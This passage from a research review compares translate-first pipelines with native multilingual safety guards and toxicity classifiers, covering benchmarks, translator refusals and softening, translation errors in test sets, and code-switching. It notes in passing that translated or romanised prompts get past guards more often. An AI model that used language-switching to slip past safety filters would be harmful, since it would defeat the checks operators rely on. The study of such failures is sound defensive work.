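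This is probably because translators handle a language worse when less text is available in it, so threats and insults are lost more often before the message reaches the English classifier. Languages with little web text usually have little labelled safety data too, so translation would help least in the languages where operators most need an alternative to classifying the original text. Bell and colleagues warn that relying on translation could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages.

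The evidence that translation helps more in languages with more web text is weaker than it looks, because the six languages with the least text, out of twelve, are also the six with AUCs below 0.5. If the labels for those six were reversed, the measured effect of translating was reversed too. Among the other ten languages in the table above, translation's lead over out-of-distribution classifiers does not rise with the amount of web text. The lead is 0.21 in Ukrainian and 0.09 in Russian, which has about thirteen times as many documents.

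The finding on translation quality rests on only seven languages, but it is more convincing because just one of them, Hindi, is among the doubtful six. The finding also agrees with the recall formula given earlier, in which a better translator preserves the harm in more messages.

### Language models as judges

The results look quite different when a language model classifies the comments. Bell and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to label each comment "toxic" or "not toxic", once in the original language and once after the same model had translated it into English. Translating first was slightly more accurate overall, and it did better in six of seven low-resource languages.

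Translation appears to help a classifier least in low-resource languages and to help a judge most in those same languages. Both can be true because the benefit of translating is the score on translated text minus the score on the original, and both scores fall in lower-resource languages. The benefit grows only when the score on the original text falls faster.

As an invented example, suppose translate-first accuracy falls from 85% in a well-resourced language to 65% in a rare one because the translations get worse. If a direct classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 65%, translation's advantage shrinks from five points to zero. If the accuracy of a judge reading the original falls from 85% to 55%, translation's advantage grows from zero to ten points. The DistilBERT model was trained specifically to detect toxicity, and some of that skill may carry over to other languages. Llama had no such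 training and had to rely on its general grasp of the language.

The same Llama model did both the translating and the judging, so this looks like the effect Etxaniz and colleagues found in question answering, where models did better on their own translations than on the original text.

The judge result shares a weakness with the web-text result. The seven languages with the least text are Amharic and the six with AUCs below 0.5. If Bell and colleagues mean these seven, the judge comparison may also be reversed.

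Other studies support it, however. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech in Urdu, cites a 2024 experiment with three low-resource South Asian languages in which translating into English also beat prompting in the original language. The fact-checking results described earlier, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, are also consistent with it, because translation helped Llama, which is weaker in Romanian and Greek, far more than Qwen. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* found that hateful memes are the exception.

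A small English classifier applied to Llama's translations beat both kinds of judge in six of the seven low-resource languages. Bell and colleagues conclude that a general language model has an advantage over small classifiers only in some better-resourced languages.

### When the translator refuses

A safety-trained translator may refuse to translate a toxic message, and the English classifier will probably score the refusal as harmless. In the recall formula, each such refusal counts as a message whose harm did not survive translation.

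To measure how often this happens, Bell and colleagues ran the translations through Minos, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is a refusal. To avoid false alarms, they counted a translation as a refusal only when that probability was above 0.95. The refusal rate is the share of all messages, toxic or not, whose translations were counted as refusals.

The comparison was between the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and a copy with extra training on translation examples. The rates appear only in a chart, so they can't be read exactly. For the ordinary model, Thai had by far the highest rate, plotted on an axis that runs to 20%. Hindi, Spanish, French, Portuguese, German, Italian, Turkish and Russian are plotted on an axis that runs to 5%, and the other eight languages, including Amharic, Tamil and Hebrew, on one that runs to 0.3%.

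Most languages in the lowest group have little web text. A model has to recognise an insult before it can refuse to translate it, so the low refusal rates in this group may partly reflect poor understanding of the languages.

Even a low refusal rate can matter, because translators probably refuse mostly toxic messages. If 5% of messages are toxic and the translator refuses 1% of all messages, every one of them toxic, a fifth of the toxic messages never reach the classifier. An operator could treat a refusal as a warning sign, though Bell and colleagues did not test this.

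The copy with translation training refused less often than the ordinary model in every language. Annotators then checked a sample of the messages in five languages that the ordinary model had apparently refused, taking up to 5% of the cases in each dataset, with a minimum of ten. The copy had produced a valid translation of every message in the sample.

| Language | Flagged cases that really were refusals | Cases the retrained model translated |
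|---|---|---|
| Thai | 100% | 100% |
| German | 100% | 100% |
| Malayalam | 75% | 100% |
| Ukrainian | 70% | 100% |
| Arabic | 40% | 100% |

The detector was unreliable in some languages. Most of the Arabic messages it flagged as refusals were not refusals, so the already low Arabic rate is probably too high. The text of the paper describes the detector's accuracy in Ukrainian as perfect, but its table lists 70%. The samples were also small. Zero refusals in ten messages would be compatible with a true rate of about one in four.

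With the translator retrained to remove refusals, the whole pipeline's AUC rose in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of web text. It stayed level or fell in the rest. The extra training may have concentrated on well-resourced languages and worsened the model's translations from others. In languages where the ordinary model refused fewer than three messages in a thousand, there was almost nothing to gain from fixing refusals.

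### Small toxicity classifiers and today's guards

The direct classifiers in this study are much weaker than current guard models. They are BERT-type encoders, most of them trained on a single collection of toxic comments. Recent guards such as PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are built on much larger language models and trained on far more safety data. The cases where translation outperformed a 102-language DistilBERT model therefore don't show that it would outperform Qwen3Guard.

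The translate-first design would improve too, because a service today could use a far better English guard and a better translator than the ones Bell and colleagues tested. They also note that none of their classifiers was trained on translated text, and Artetxe and colleagues found that such training helps a great deal.

Filtering requests to an AI is also a different task from filtering abusive comments. An insult often depends on one word with no good English equivalent, while a request for malware or a poison usually depends on its subject, which translation should preserve better. Translating first may therefore work better for AI requests. However, today's native guards were built for such requests, so their advantage over the old classifiers should be greatest there.

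The datasets differ in source and in what their annotators counted as toxic, so the scores can't be compared between languages. Bell and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as general trends rather than findings about any particular language.

### An earlier comparison on Reddit

Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) made a smaller but better-controlled comparison in *Multilingual Content Moderation*. They collected 1.8 million Reddit comments and recorded which ones moderators had removed. They trained classifiers on about 1.35 million of the English comments, then tested them on communities in German, French and Spanish. XLM-R read the original text, while the English-only RoBERTa read translations. Both learned from the same labelled examples, unlike the classifiers that Bell and colleagues compared.

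| Language | Removed comments in the test (approx.) | AUC, original text | AUC, translated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,520 | 0.694 | 0.712 |
| French | 110 | 0.643 | 0.716 |
| Spanish | 630 | 0.639 | 0.643 |

Translating comments into English first scored higher than classifying them in the original language in German, French and Spanish, but only the French lead was large, and it is based on about 110 removed comments. On test sets with equal numbers of removed and kept comments, the French lead fell by more than half and the German lead almost disappeared. Translating the training data into each language instead did worse than both of these methods in German and French, and slightly worse in Spanish.

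None of these scores is high, because the task is hard. More than 70% of the removed comments that Ye and colleagues checked by hand were not offensive. Moderators had removed them for breaking other rules, such as bans on self-promotion, and those rules differ between communities.

Ye and colleagues nevertheless thought the multilingual model might be the better choice in practice. It performed almost as well as translation in most cases, and the operator didn't have to maintain an extra translation model for every language. The second reason is now somewhat weaker, because one translator can cover dozens of languages.

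### What current guards could gain from translation

No published study appears to have run a current native guard on both original messages and their machine translations. In October 2026, Demirkiran and Ernstberger's paper on agent guards still listed translating first as an untested idea. The experiment would be fairly easy. It needs a few hundred labelled messages per language that people wrote in that language, a translator, and two runs of the guard.

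Some recent benchmarks come close to a direct comparison because they score a guard on English and non-English versions of the same material. The English version is usually the source text or written by a person, so it serves as a nearly perfect translation. The gap between the two scores is therefore roughly the most that translation could improve that guard's score, and a real translation system would improve it by less.

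*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, covering Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. For its general part, native speakers corrected machine translations of 600 English prompts. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which summarise precision and recall over all thresholds.

The African and RTP-LX figures below are F1 scores. The African figures come from the benchmark by Abdullahi and colleagues, in which guards check whether an assistant's replies follow a written policy. The RTP-LX figures come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a guardrail platform, and the second RTP-LX column is an average over languages.

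| Test | Guard | English | Other languages | Most translation could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian, general prompts | Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 3.5 |
| | Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| | PolyGuard 7B | 92.2 | 85.2 | 7.0 |
| | Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 |
| | PolyGuard 0.5B | 91.3 | 75.8 | 15.5 |
| African, policy checks | CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 19.8 |
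| | Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 41.8 | 21.9 |
| | PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.9 | −2.6 |
| RTP-LX prompts | WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 43.9 | 50.0 |
| | Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 92.1 | 85.0 | 7.1 |

The RTP-LX rows show how much has changed since 2024. With WildGuard, an English guard, translating could have added up to 50 points. With Qwen3Guard it could add about seven. (F1 on this set says little about false alarms, as explained earlier, so the second gap may hide some.)

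In the Southeast Asian languages, translation can improve the best guards very little. A translator that dropped the harmful meaning from even a few percent of unsafe prompts could cancel a gain of 3.5 points. The half-billion-parameter PolyGuard has much more to gain, but an operator who chose it for its speed would lose that speed by adding a translator.

Some of the difficulty is unrelated to language. Another part of the benchmark contains requests for content that breaks local taboos or misleads people about them. Guards scored about 36 points lower on these prompts than on the general ones, and the drop was the same in English as in the local languages. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since fewer of these prompts count as unsafe. Still, even a perfect translation would not supply the knowledge of local taboos, such as those in Myanmar, that a guard needs to classify these prompts.

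Tasawong and colleagues also tested X-Guard, the translate-first system that performed comparably to Llama Guard 3 in the earlier comparison. On the general prompts, X-Guard scored 80.7 outside English, ten points below Qwen3Guard. It also trailed by ten points in English, so its evaluator was the main problem. On prompts that local people wrote about their own culture, X-Guard scored slightly higher than Qwen3Guard in English (97.0 to 96.3) but much lower in the local languages (86.1 to 95.3). This pattern would be expected if X-Guard's translator was running in this test and garbled local references.

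Translation could help much more in the African languages. The highest-scoring guard in English was the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that checks text against rules the operator supplies. Its F1 was 97.3 in English and 78.3 in the African languages. A translate-first pipeline could therefore lose a good deal of meaning in translation and still be more accurate than classifying the original text.

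Part of that gap came from translating the policy. When Abdullahi and colleagues kept the policy in English and left only the dialogue in the African language, the same guard scored 84.9. Qwen3Guard, though, did worse with this mixture than with everything in the African language. The dialogues were also machine-translated from English, and although the benchmark leaves out the worst translations, errors in the rest may have lowered the non-English scores.

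Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0-Poly misses 22.2% of harmful responses in Hindi and 4.6% in English. Suppose that the guard does as well on translations that preserve the harm as on ordinary English, and flags other translations as rarely as it flags safe English text. By the recall formula, translating Hindi first would then catch more harm if the translator preserved it in at least 81% of harmful responses, which a good Hindi translator can probably do. The threshold is about 92% for Thai and almost 99% for the ten European languages other than English.

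Guards may have more trouble in some languages than these benchmarks suggest. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five open systems, two of them current multilingual guards, on hateful statements and harmless ones that look similar. In Arabic, even the more capable systems did little better than chance. In Bell and colleagues' study, a small classifier reading Arabic directly had an AUC of 0.92 and beat translation. The harmless lookalikes are evidently much harder to classify than ordinary comments, and nobody seems to have tested whether translating them would help.

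For agent guards, the possible gain from translation shrinks as models improve. Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the language of the user's request, so the change in a guard's errors is roughly what translating the request back could undo. One 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model missed 7.4 percentage points more attacks when the request was in Amharic, and a 30-billion-parameter one wrongly blocked 5.0 points more harmless actions. The steady results of Gemini 3.8 Flash, mentioned earlier, don't prove that it reads all five languages equally well, because it gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the user's request.

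## What translation changes, in messages and in test sets

The estimates of how much translation could improve today's guards treated the English version of each message as a perfect translation. Real translation removes some threats and adds others. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation for 1,600 languages, calls these "deleted toxicity", where the output has fewer toxic items than the source, and "added toxicity", where it has more. In a translate-first pipeline, deleted toxicity lowers recall and added toxicity raises the false-positive rate.

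The paper concentrates on added toxicity because, in the developers' experience, people who use translations mind it more than toxicity that translation removes. Someone running a filter may well care more about the removed toxicity. If developers tune a translator to avoid adding insults and it leans towards mild wording as a result, the change could help readers but make filtering worse.

### Insults that turn mild and curses that turn hateful

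Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024), in *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, had GPT-3.5 look for hate speech against LGBTQ people in social media posts, first in the original language and then in its own English translation. Native speakers then examined some of the posts it got wrong. In one Tamil post, the writer asks whether someone is "a 9", which is slang for a transgender person. GPT-3.5 translated this taunt as a compliment, "you are a 9 out of 10".

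Other errors were similar. A southern Italian slur for gay men became "a rich man", apparently because it resembles "ricco", the Italian for "rich". A Chinese word for a house-husband became "woman". In another Tamil post, the writer threatens to hit somebody with a slipper, but GPT-3.5 mistook "with a slipper" for a person's name, and the translation lost the threat.

Translation can also make a message sound harsher. Italians sometimes swear by insulting the Madonna. One such outburst had nothing to do with gay people, but its word-for-word English translation reads as sexual abuse, and GPT-3.5 labelled it hateful.

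Even an accurate translation can change how a message comes across. Zhang and colleagues picked out 30 prompts that native speakers had rated as perfectly translated but that models handled very differently from the English. The native speakers felt that five of them had become less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the original.

Safety training may lead a translation model to soften unsafe messages. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, describe a team that tried using ChatGPT to translate a Chinese–English test set. ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and sometimes altered unsafe answers while translating them, so the team switched to Baidu Translate. An operator can learn to spot refusals, but a softened translation looks like any other harmless message.

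The rates below, in percent, give some idea of the loss in performance. They are calculated from the precision and recall that Chan and colleagues report and the share of hateful posts in each dataset.

| Text | Recall, original | Recall, translated | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 74 | 66 | 15 | 17 |
| Italian | 89 | 68 | 73 | 57 |
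| Tamil mixed with English | 50 | 29 | 15 | 7 |

Recall fell in all three. The Chinese result is the clearest, because the false-positive rate hardly moved. In Italian, GPT-3.5 flagged 79% of the original posts, so it was barely telling hateful from harmless, and translation mainly made it flag less. (The paper names Chinese as the language that lost most, but this rests on an agreement score identical to the one for Tamil, probably a copying error. Precision and recall imply a score about twice as high.)

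Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, once on original posts and once on translated ones. The version that used the originals had the higher F1 in every case: 84 against 74 in Italian, 81 against 77 in Chinese, and 54 against 40 in the mixed Tamil. The other version had trained on translations, so unfamiliarity with their style probably explains little of the gap. More likely, translation removed information the model needed. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, and a current one would know more of this slang.

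### Five models label Urdu posts and their translations

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) measured how often translation changes a verdict. They asked five language models to label Urdu social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English, with instructions not to soften them, and labelled its own translations. The posts came from five existing datasets, and each model labelled about 4,500 of them in both languages. The models refused only 29 of nearly 23,000 translations, so refusals had little effect on the results.

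The table gives percentages of all posts. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Model | Label changed | Flagged only in translation | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 18.0 | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 6.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6 | 9.9 | 21.7 |

Two of the five datasets use Latin letters, and labels changed least in those, so the rates for Urdu in its own script must be higher than these averages.

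Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the posts in the second column "missed in Urdu", which assumes that the English verdict was right, but it may not have been. The label would include a post that teases a friend with a rough Urdu expression, if the model correctly passes the original but flags the translation because the translator turned the expression into a plain insult. It would also include a post where the expression really is an insult and the model fails to detect it in Urdu, in which case the English verdict is correct.

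The study could have scored each version against the datasets' human labels, but it reports no accuracy for either. The labels also have problems. All five models classified the original versions of 1,216 posts as normal, though annotators had labelled them hateful. In a pilot, the researchers found a post labelled hateful that defended a religious minority.

Rewording a post without changing its language would probably change some labels too. The study's English control set can't show how many, because its "original" and "translated" versions are the same text, so the rate of label changes is zero by construction.

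The study doesn't report how often a model flags a post in Urdu but passes its translation, which is the number an operator considering a translate-first pipeline would most want. A chart shows labels moving from hateful or offensive to normal, especially in the two small open models, Llama and Qwen. The last column of the table gives only an upper limit on such cases, because it also counts changes between "hateful" and "offensive", which wouldn't matter to a filter that blocks both.

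Each model had done its own translation, so Kara-Isitt and colleagues checked whether using outside translators would change the results. They translated 125 posts again with Google Translate and a small version of NLLB, and had three of the models label them. These are the percentages of labels that differed from the label for the original Urdu.

| Model | Own translation | Google Translate | NLLB |
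|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 12.0 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8 | 15.2 | 24.0 |

Google's translations changed about as many labels as the models' own, while NLLB's changed many more, which the researchers attribute to NLLB's weaker Urdu. Labels based on the Google and NLLB translations matched for only 77% to 86% of posts. Switching translators therefore changed the label on roughly one post in five, at least as often as switching from the original Urdu to a good translation did. A service that changes its translator should expect to retest its filter.

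The sample is too small to show much about missed harm. For Claude, the share of posts flagged only in translation fell from 3.2% to 1.6% with either outside translator, or from four posts to two.

### Harm labels for answers in Igbo and Swahili

A filter that checks a chatbot's answers faces the same problem. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied AI agents that fetch web pages. They had GPT-4o grade the agents' answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted a grade of 3 or more as harmful. To check the grades, they translated a sample of the answers into English with NLLB and had GPT-4o grade the translations.

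In the first two rows, the agent received its request in Igbo or Swahili. In the other two, the request was in English and the agent had instructions to answer in Igbo or Swahili.

| Answers | Number | Same label (%) | Safe, then harmful | Harmful, then safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, request in Igbo | 163 | 72.4 | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili, request in Swahili | 148 | 83.1 | 18 | 7 |
| Igbo, request in English | 169 | 85.8 | 20 | 4 |
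| Swahili, request in English | 171 | 90.1 | 8 | 9 |

In three of the four groups, translation moved labels towards "harmful" by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o may miss harm in Igbo that it detects in English, which would favour translating first. This would agree with the finding in *Translate, then Detect* that language models judge text in low-resource languages better after translation. Another possible explanation is that many of the smaller agents' Igbo answers were garbled or beside the point, and the translator turned them into fluent English that looked more like real help with a crime. No native speaker of Igbo or Swahili checked the labels, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

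Most of the disagreement was over borderline answers. When Nawal and colleagues counted only grades of 4 and 5 as harmful, the labels matched for 90% to 95% of answers. Answers graded 3, in which the agent went along with the request without taking precautions, are hard to judge in any language.

They repeated the check with Microsoft's translator on about half of the answers. For Igbo answers to Igbo requests, the labels from the two translations matched only 73% of the time, and all three versions got the same label 60% of the time. Agreement among all three was highest for Swahili answers to English requests, at 86%.

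Changing the judge made about as much difference as changing the language. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the original answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 80% of those in Igbo and 86% of those in Swahili. About half of the answers in all these samples were harmful, so the figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, where most messages are plainly safe and few labels are likely to change.

### Most multilingual test sets begin in English

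Translation can also make a test set unreliable if it changes which label a prompt should get. Benchmark makers often write or collect prompts in English, label them, translate them into other languages and keep the original labels.

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and ten test general language ability. Native speakers wrote all the material in eight. Two were entirely translated, two were entirely synthetic, and 25 combined methods. Translation from English was still the most common method. For example, PolyGuard's developers machine-translated 77% of its training set. The safety benchmarks averaged 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how far the data originated in the language being tested.

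Those scores are rough. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two authors agreed exactly on only 51% of the scores, and their agreement on native data was not much better than chance. They then tightened the definitions and revised the scores, but their disagreement shows how hard it is to decide whether a mixed dataset counts as native.

Careful work can repair many translations. For LinguaSafe, a safety benchmark in 12 languages, a language model adapted the machine translations and people corrected them. According to Mustafa and Wu, this cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. But much of the material was first written in English, and a corrected translation contains only the harms that somebody thought of in English. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard for Southeast Asia, criticizes translated training data for often leaving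 out local food, traditions, history and places.

Writing test prompts in each language is slow and expensive. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Professionals earned between 19 and 54 dollars an hour to adapt RTP-LX's prompts to 28 languages. Writing prompts in the original language also doesn't guarantee a balanced set. About two thirds of the contributors to one Arabic benchmark came from Egypt.

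Scores are also harder to compare across languages when each language has its own test material. In one shared task on hate speech, the best system scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of northeast India, and 0.81 in English. The Bodo annotators agreed with each other far more than the English annotators did, and the Bodo posts were easier to classify.

### How translated tests flatter both designs

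Suppose a benchmark's makers translate "How do I pick a lock?" into Thai. A translate-first pipeline turns the Thai back into English and probably recovers something close to the original sentence, which is the kind of text its guard was trained on. Because the sentence was first written in English, it doesn't test whether the pipeline can handle the slang and local nicknames that can appear in messages originally written in Thai.

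Translated tests give native guards a different advantage. Most of these guards were trained on machine-translated English examples, so the tests resemble their training data in style and subject.

In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) found signs of both effects in XNLI, the test of sentence pairs described earlier. XNLI's Spanish examples are professional translations from English, so for comparison the researchers had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new examples. They also trained models on machine-translated text and on English that had been translated into another language and back. The table gives accuracy for the English-only RoBERTa on machine translations into English and for the multilingual XLM-R on the Spanish itself.

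| Spanish test examples | Training data | RoBERTa, translated into English | XLM-R, Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | Original English | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| Translated from English | Best translated version | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| Written in Spanish | Original English | 79.0 | 81.0 |
| Written in Spanish | Best translated version | 80.5 | 81.4 |

On Spanish text translated from English, translate-first trailed by 0.9 points under ordinary training, and under the best training the two methods tied. On text originally written in Spanish, it trailed by 2.0 and 0.9 points, respectively. The translated test therefore favored translate-first by about one point. This difference is small, and part of it may come from the two tests using different translation systems and different text. Spanish is also easy to translate, so the bias could be larger in Thai or Amharic.

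The last column shows the advantage of training on translated data, which for XLM-R was almost two points on translated Spanish but only 0.4 on Spanish that people had written. Training on machine-translated Finnish also helped on the translated Spanish, nearly as much as training on machine-translated Spanish did. XLM-R seems to have learned the style of translated text more than Spanish itself. A similar effect may inflate the results of guards such as CREST, which did well on machine-translated tests in languages left out of its safety training.

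For guards, the best evidence of bias towards translate-first systems comes from X-Guard's results on the Southeast Asian benchmark by Tasawong and colleagues, who argue that such a test can capture local harms only if native speakers write it from scratch. On the prompts that began in English, X-Guard trailed Qwen3Guard by no more in the local languages than in English, so translating didn't seem to hurt its performance. It fell further behind in the local languages only on the prompts that local people had written. But those prompts are also about local culture, which may be harder to translate than everyday requests.

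### How many translated prompts are wrong

Translated test sets also contain mistakes. MultiJail consists of 315 English prompts and their human translations into nine other languages. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems, together 11% of those rated.

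Translating a test set can make harmful prompts less harmful. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and a question about which drugs would be most profitable to sell to children became one about medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. A guard that passes the Chinese question is arguably right, but the benchmark would count it as a miss.

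Some of the English originals are flawed too. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless on their face. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

Such mistakes distort individual results more than averages. For each prompt and language, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder the prompt was for chat models than its difficulty in English would predict. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these estimates, although bad translations were common among the most extreme cases. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) scored every translation in its tests automatically and had native speakers rate 50 prompts per language. It also found that the differences in translation quality were far too small to explain the differences in the models' behaviour.

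Both studies concern chat models, not guards, and both ask whether the translation is faithful. Even a faithful translation of an American's question is not what someone in Lagos would type. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) therefore tests chat models on English prompts, translations and versions adapted to each culture. Translations without cultural adaptation got past the safeguards of several open models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English prompts did.

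Some researchers treat results on machine-translated prompts as a lower limit on the real problem. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five languages and none to 75 in English, and says the true gap is probably larger. It relies on Abdullahi and colleagues, whose African test starts from questions that local experts supplied. But their dialogues are also machine-translated, and a bad translation can raise or lower a score, because it may confuse a model into giving an unsafe answer or remove the harm and make the model look safe.

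### Guards on cases that native speakers wrote or checked

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version: a list of offensive words, an XLM-R toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard. Native-speaking experts wrote or validated the test cases, which cover eleven languages. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops tools for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. The paper argues for filters based on behaviour instead of words, so all three have an interest in the result. They disclose this interest, and they didn't test any Tuteliq product.

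The harmful cases, about 140 per language, are hateful statements without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones, about 900 per language, look like hate but aren't. Some quote a hateful remark to reject it, and one English case reads "We fought hard for queer rights." The guards were tested on all the harmful cases and at least 418 of the harmless ones in each language.

The table gives AUC for the guards. For the native speakers, it gives the average of their recall and the share of harmless cases they passed, which equals AUC when a judge answers only yes or no. "Nine languages" means English, Mandarin and seven European languages.

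| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Nine languages, average | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

A larger guard helped a great deal in nine languages but hardly at all in Arabic and Hindi, although PolyGuard's training covered both. Native speakers separated the harmless Arabic cases from the hateful ones well, so the cases were readable. PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless cases in Arabic, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, compared with at most 6% in the nine languages. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged only 29% of the harmless Arabic cases but missed 63% of the hateful ones.

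These guards were tested on detecting hateful remarks, but they were built to classify requests to an AI system under a broad safety policy. PolyGuard flagged 61% of the harmless cases even in English, so many of its errors have nothing to do with language. The cases also come from templates and aren't translations of one another, so some languages may have harder cases.

Even so, the drop from English to Arabic is large enough to matter to an operator with Arabic-speaking users. Arabic is also a good candidate for translating first, because the same guards scored 0.84 and 0.87 on the English cases. The translator would have to preserve the difference between making a hateful remark and quoting one to reject it, which seems easier than preserving slang.

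### How many test cases each language needs

A gap between the best and worst language can appear by luck alone. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a guard with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, tested on 100 cases per language. The gap between its best and worst scores averaged 9.2 percentage points.

The result follows from a standard approximation:

Expected gap ≈ d × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

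Here p is the error rate, n is the number of cases per language, and d depends on the number of languages. The square root is the typical random error in one language's score, here 3 points. For ten languages d is about 3.08, meaning that the highest and lowest scores usually lie about three such errors apart by chance, so the expected gap is 3.08 × 3, or 9.2 points. With 400 cases per language, the expected gap falls to 4.6 points. With twenty languages and 100 cases each, it is 11.1 points.

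Applied to X-Guard's results in seven languages, with 500 texts in each, the formula gives an expected gap of about 5 points. X-Guard's accuracy ranged from 70.4% to 85.0%, so most of that spread is probably real. In Sabadin and colleagues' own test, the larger Qwen3Guard's false-positive rates differed by 11.2 points between languages, no more than chance would produce. Its miss rates differed by 68.6 points, when chance would give about 23.5. (The chance figure is that high because each language's hateful cases come from only about 20 templates, and cases from one template tend to succeed or fail together.)

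If a filter's error rate is 20% in one language and 10% in the others, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the worse rate is 15%, the test needs about 800. These numbers apply separately to each kind of error, so to detect the larger gap, an operator needs about 200 unsafe messages per language to measure recall and 200 safe ones to measure false alarms.

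Unsafe messages are the hardest to collect. If 3% of real traffic is unsafe, finding 200 such messages by random sampling means labelling nearly 7,000 in each language. Translating an English test set avoids this labelling and can still reveal a guard that fails badly in some language. But to choose between translating messages and classifying the originals, operators need messages that their users actually wrote.

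## Mixed-language and romanised text

Users often combine two or more languages in one message, which is called code-switching. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal for millions of people on social media and messaging apps. Linguists sometimes reserve "code-switching" for changes between sentences and call changes within a sentence "code-mixing". The distinction matters for filters because software can split a message into sentences much more easily than it can sort its words by language.

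Many people also write romanised text, which is their language in Latin letters instead of its usual script. Someone in Delhi might type "Kal meeting hai, please remind kar dena" ("There's a meeting tomorrow, please remind me"), which is Hindi in Latin letters with three English words. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that speakers of Bangla (Bengali) write it online in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu.

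Most people who mix languages aren't trying to evade a filter, but some are, and researchers who test filters imitate them. Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on English, mixed and romanised Urdu. The models detected harm less well in the mixed and romanised messages, and did worst on passive suicidal ideation, a wish to be dead without a plan to act on it. A service that misses such a message may fail to offer help to someone who needs it.

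### Where each design is exposed

A translate-first pipeline can fail at language detection, before it translates anything. The detector normally gives each message one label, and the Delhi sentence could plausibly get "English", "Hindi" or the name of another language written in Latin letters. If the detector labels it English, the sentence goes untranslated to an English guard that can recognise only three of its seven words. Labelling each word is harder, since a word can combine a root from one language with an ending from another. Researchers are still working on the problem, for example in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026).

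The translator is the next weak point. It may copy unfamiliar words into the English output, where the guard can't process them either, or it may mistranslate them. Romanised words are easy to mistranslate because Latin spelling removes distinctions that the original script makes. Kabir and colleagues point out that romanised Bangla has no standard spelling, merges long and short vowels, and uses "s" for several different consonants. Similarly, people writing romanised Hindi may type "kal" both for "tomorrow" and for a word with a longer vowel that can mean "death", so a mistranslation can add or remove a threat.

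A native guard skips both steps, but developers usually train it on examples that are each in one language and in standard spelling. It may perform well on Hindi and English separately but have had few labelled training examples that mix them. PolyGuard's training data included Hindi, for example, but the model performed close to chance on romanised Hindi hate speech.

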